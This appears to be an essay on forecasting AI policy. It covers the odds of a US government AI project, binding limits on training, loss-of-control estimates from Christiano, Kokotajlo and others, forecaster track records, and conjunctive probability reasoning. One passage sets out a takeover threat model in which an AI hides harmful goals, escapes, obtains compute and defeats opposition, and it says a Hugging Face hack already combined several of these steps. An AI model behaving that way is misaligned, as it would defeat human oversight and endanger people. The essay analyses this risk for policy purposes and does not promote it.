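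The organisers used the IDEA method ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each participant first made a private estimate, then saw everyone else's estimates and reasons under pseudonyms. The organisers showed the group data on 35 past American innovations. The government had led 78% of the megaprojects, 63% of the ambitious science and engineering projects, 57% of the technologies with both civilian and military uses, 40% of the general-purpose technologies, and 23% of the advances in AI. After a discussion, participants made final estimates without having to reach a consensus, and the organisers averaged them.

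Participants' average estimate of the probability that AI would become a government project was 34%, with a 90% interval of 11% to 61%. The policy experts gave 40% and the forecasters 28%. A simple statistical model that weighted the five groups of innovations equally gave 59%, so participants thought this outcome was less likely for AI than for most of these technologies. Eight of the eleven raised their estimates after seeing the historical data, but most final estimates were close to the original ones.

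| How the government would lead | Chance | A reason participants gave against it |
|---|---|---|
| A consortium of several laboratories | 14% | Rival companies may work together badly |
| A contract with one company | 9% | The government won't want to pick a winner |
| A government laboratory | 4% | These laboratories are far behind in chips and talent |
| Nationalising a company partway through the project | 4% | The public and lobbyists would oppose it |
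| Legally compelling a company to build it | 3% | Companies already want to build it |

These are probabilities that the government will take control to build AI, and they are weak evidence about whether it would take control to stop it. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when training started and stopped, and also acquired the finished model. The organisers give the example of a president who receives daily reports on a company's training run and can halt it at any time. That is strong control, but it would count as a "no" because the government doesn't acquire the model. A merger of the country's AI projects to beat China could count as a "yes". Participants most often cited national security, especially the threat from China, as their reason for expecting a government project, and they put the chance that the military or intelligence agencies would run such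 a project at 46%.

Nationalisation and compulsion together got only 7%, which suggests that participants didn't expect Washington to coerce AI companies. That is a bad sign for strict controls. But some of the participants' other objections don't apply to stopping AI, because a government can forbid a training run without hiring the best researchers or spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

The forecasting site Metaculus gave a lower figure in 2025, a 13% chance that a government project would develop "transformative AI". Both forecasts are about a different question, and they are out of date because they predate the hacks of July 2026 and the government's June restrictions on Anthropic.

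### The odds of a slowdown

The Plan A team's estimate of a 5–20% chance for its own plan, or something like it, is much closer to a forecast of strict controls. Daniel Kokotajlo told Lawfare on 3 August 2026 that, after the Hugging Face hack, he had raised his personal odds of Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered those of Plan D, in which the United States races at full speed, from 30% to 20%. He was also encouraged that more than 1,000 AI company employees had asked for the means to slow down, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed the request. He said the companies' stated plan had basically been Plan D until recently.

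Kokotajlo's estimate for an all-out race fell by ten points, but his estimate for Plan A rose by only three. The other seven points went to the remaining possibilities, which now total 62%. In Plan C, the United States slows down by a few months but keeps its lead. In Plan B, it also holds China back, by anything from stricter export controls to missile strikes. Plan S is the long shutdown. Some versions of B and C might include binding limits on training, but Kokotajlo's numbers don't show how many. It is therefore possible to expect governments to reject a reckless race without expecting strict controls.

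Since August, the heads of the leading companies have asked to slow down, Trump has refused, and the Democrats have won Congress by a wide margin. It isn't obvious whether these events should raise or lower the 18% estimate.

Few public forecasts cover a legal cap on training or a treaty that includes one. A forecasting site could ask whether the United States or China will have a binding limit on the size of training runs by 2030. That forecast would be more useful to a legislator than another estimate of when superintelligence will arrive.

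### How likely is loss of control?

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training chatbots from human feedback and later led safety work at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. When he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board on 9 September, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that these numbers were his subjective beliefs rather than results from a precise model.

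Two months later he sounded more alarmed, warning of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" in a lecture published in 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). In a takeover, as he uses the term, AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and a president who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. He would expect a roughly even chance of this if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes the real chance is much lower, but still calls it "exceptionally high" with realistic government responses.

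Christiano may have raised his estimate since September, or he may consider 15% exceptionally high. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in two months he had raised his odds of a sustained acceleration in AI progress from 50% to about two thirds, with low confidence. If all of the risk he saw in September depended on such an acceleration, that change alone would raise his estimate from 15% to 20%. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he also sees no evidence that AI will slow down by itself in the next four years.

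Other estimates vary enormously. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) cites Geoffrey Hinton, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger and new forecasts by AI models. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) contrasts Dario Amodei's estimate with those of an expert panel, and *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* (Hanania) reports the results of a December 2024 survey.

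| Source of the estimate | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 25% in the next few decades | Human extinction |
| Christiano, in September | 15% in three years | Irreversible loss of control |
| Hubinger | More than 10% in a decade | AI kills everyone |
| Hinton | 10% is "not unreasonable" | Doom, with no date |
| Surveyed researchers | 1%, 10% and 25% (lower quartile, median, upper quartile) | Extinction or extreme disempowerment |
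| AI forecasters | Under 0.5% by 2030, under 5% by 2050 | AI kills about a billion people |
| Expert panel | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 | A catastrophe related to AI |

The estimates differ partly because they define the outcome differently. People could lose control of AI without a billion deaths, at least at first. But Christiano thinks most people could die if humans lost control, so the 50-fold gap between his estimate and the expert panel's is mostly a real disagreement about the risk.

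Kokotajlo is more pessimistic than anyone in the table. Rodriguez and Cox report that he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments carry out Plan A, and that he doesn't expect anyone to solve the technical problems of controlling AI in time.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who expect AI to spread slowly, think governments should ignore all such probability estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, reposted in 2026, they argue that the estimates are guesses that look like the output of a tested method. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would act on it without seeing the evidence. They also think a democratic government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They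 don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

In GZERO Media's *The AI risks being ignored* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer objects to the emphasis on doom for another reason, arguing that it distracts people from crises that are almost certain in the short term, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and market disruptions.

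Christiano agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that there is no model or set of past cases from which to calculate a probability. Nobody has validated the low estimates either, so a government that dismisses 15% as a guess can't take reassurance from 0.3%.

A commenter on Hanania's article argues that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction would justify much the same policies. That seems right for modest measures such as incident reports and better security. It is less clear for a halt lasting decades, which could delay new medicines and would give governments a lot of power over research. Someone who puts the chance at 0.3% could reasonably oppose such a halt and still support the modest measures.

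Another commenter points out that some optimistic forecasters may be assuming that governments will restrict AI. If so, it would be circular to cite their low risk estimates as a reason not to restrict it. The same problem affects any comparison between the chances of strict controls and of loss of control, because each depends on the other. For example, suppose the risk is 50% in a reckless race, as Christiano thinks, and 15% under Plan A, as Kokotajlo thinks. Then making Plan A ten percentage points more likely, and the race ten points less likely, would reduce the overall risk by 3.5 points.

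### Who has been right so far?

*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Anyone who assumed that what the leaders predicted within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

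Some of the errors were large. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026. The researchers' 1%, 10% and 25% estimates of extinction or disempowerment probably come from the same survey. If so, many of them were judging the danger of a technology they expected to arrive decades later than it did.

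Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40%, and the actual score was 40.7%) and fairly close on most other tests. The big miss was on Cybench, which tests hacking, the ability that later alarmed Washington. AI scored 82%, while the median forecast was 62%.

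A good record of forecasting AI capabilities may not carry over to politics. Forecasters can extend trends in benchmark scores and revenue, but they have no similar trend for predicting whether Trump will sign a bill. Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts because AI has moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. But Kokotajlo and his co-authors didn't foresee that several American companies would compete for the lead, or that their leaders would ask for slower progress.

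Todd also agreed with most forecasters that AI wouldn't have large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. People who greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve still correctly expected the economy to react slowly. Governments may also react slowly, in which case forecasters who expect fast AI progress and little change in policy would be right about both.

Superforecasters have forecast political events well, but mostly over short periods. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which they predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. A treaty in 2029 is two or three years away, and their forecast of it would also depend on how capable they expect AI to be by then, which is something they have a poor record of predicting.

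Combining the two groups' forecasts would make sense. Political forecasters could estimate what governments would do if AI were doing most of its own research by 2028, and people with better records on AI could estimate the chance of that happening. AI systems might soon help with such questions. One won the Metaculus Cup in September, a contest that included questions on whether an American state or a European Union country would restrict data centres. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions, like the one for political forecasters, among those AI systems have yet to prove they can answer.

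### Multiplying the conditions

Strict controls require leaders to want restraint, have the legal power to impose it, act in time, be able to check compliance, bind their rivals, and do all of this before control becomes impossible. Purely as an illustration, if each of these six conditions has a 70% chance of being met and they are independent, the chance that all six are met is 0.7^6, or about 12%.

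The combined probability depends heavily on how likely each condition is assumed to be. It is 5% if each condition is 60% likely, 26% at 80%, and 53% at 90%. An estimate of 70% also seems high for the first condition while Trump is president. If that condition were 20% likely and the others stayed at 70%, the combined probability would be about 3%.

But the conditions aren't independent. A crisis could persuade the president, Congress and Beijing at the same time. It could also make things worse if it came after a dangerous model had already spread. In the table, each condition still has an average probability of 70%, and only the correlation between conditions changes.

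| How the conditions are linked | Chance that all six hold |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 12% |
| A crisis, which is 30% likely, raises each one to 90%. Without a crisis, each is 61% | 20% |
| The same crisis raises the first five to 90% but comes late, so the sixth falls to 30%. Without a crisis, the sixth is 87% | 11% |
| All six hold or fail together | 70% |

A helpful crisis therefore raises the total from 12% to 20%, and a late one cancels the gain. These numbers are invented, like the first ones, but they illustrate how the timing of a crisis could matter as much as whether one happens.

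It is better to estimate each of the six conditions assuming the earlier ones have been met than to multiply six separate guesses. If the president really wants to stop training, for example, Congress is probably worried too, so he is more likely to get the legal power than he is today. Estimates made this way will usually be higher, and skipping this step can make almost any outcome with a long list of obstacles look impossible.

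The list of requirements may also include some that aren't necessary. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes an AI forecaster that gave a 7% chance that the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It reasoned from a "tough conjunctive chain" of four requirements, including that someone could measure the decline, but the rate could halve without anyone measuring it. Similarly, a one-year American limit on training might not need Chinese consent, though a ten-year limit probably would.

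Sceptics can make the same mistake about loss of control. A takeover seems to require an AI that has harmful goals, hides them, escapes, obtains computing power and defeats everyone who tries to stop it. An AI good enough to do one of these things is more likely to manage the others, so multiplying five separate probabilities understates the risk. The Hugging Face hack already combined several of these steps. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of Christiano's argument, the main things missing from the hack were the ambition to take over completely and a view of humans as obstacles.

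The Plan A team estimates a 5–20% chance of limits on training that bind both the United States and China before AI takes over most AI research, which seems about right. The lower half of that range is more realistic if nothing shocking happens before January 2029. A temporary order against one American company is considerably more likely, since the government has already issued one that restricted access to finished models, and the FRONTIER Act would let the government suspend development.

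### Why detailed stories are persuasive

Adding detail to a story makes it more believable, even though each detail makes it less likely to come true. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the next year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, but the second group's typical estimate was about three times as high because the invasion gave them a reason for the break.

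*AI 2027* describes dozens of steps, any of which might not happen. Even if each step is the most likely continuation of the last, the whole path can still be very unlikely. If a story has 20 steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before, the whole story has about a 1% chance of happening.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that his median date for AGI was 2027 when the team started writing, 2028 when it published, 2030 by the end of 2025, and around 2028 again by August 2026. His co-author Scott Alexander expects slower progress, giving a 25% chance in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten) that AI able to do 90% of knowledge work will arrive by 2027 and a 50% chance that it will arrive by 2034.

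A detailed scenario has an advantage over a vague warning because people can check it later. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo grades an essay he wrote in 2021 about the following five years. Few politicians or company heads have made predictions specific enough to grade.

Scenarios can also expose flaws in plans. Kokotajlo gives the example of the Battle of Midway in 1942. In one Japanese navy war game before the battle, the officer playing the Americans placed a fleet to the north and destroyed the Japanese force. The planners dismissed the result because the Americans weren't supposed to know the Japanese were coming. The Americans did know, and the real battle went very similarly. The war game was useful whether or not its outcome was likely, because it showed that the plan depended on secrecy.

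Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) describes a scenario that Stephen Casper and colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center used in October 2026. They imagined a terrorist attack with AI that caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and worked backwards to how it might have happened. They think the attackers would probably use either an open-weight model or a poorly protected closed one. Such an attack would frighten leaders, but it would point them towards better safeguards and a ban on publishing model weights, which they could adopt without restricting the largest training runs.
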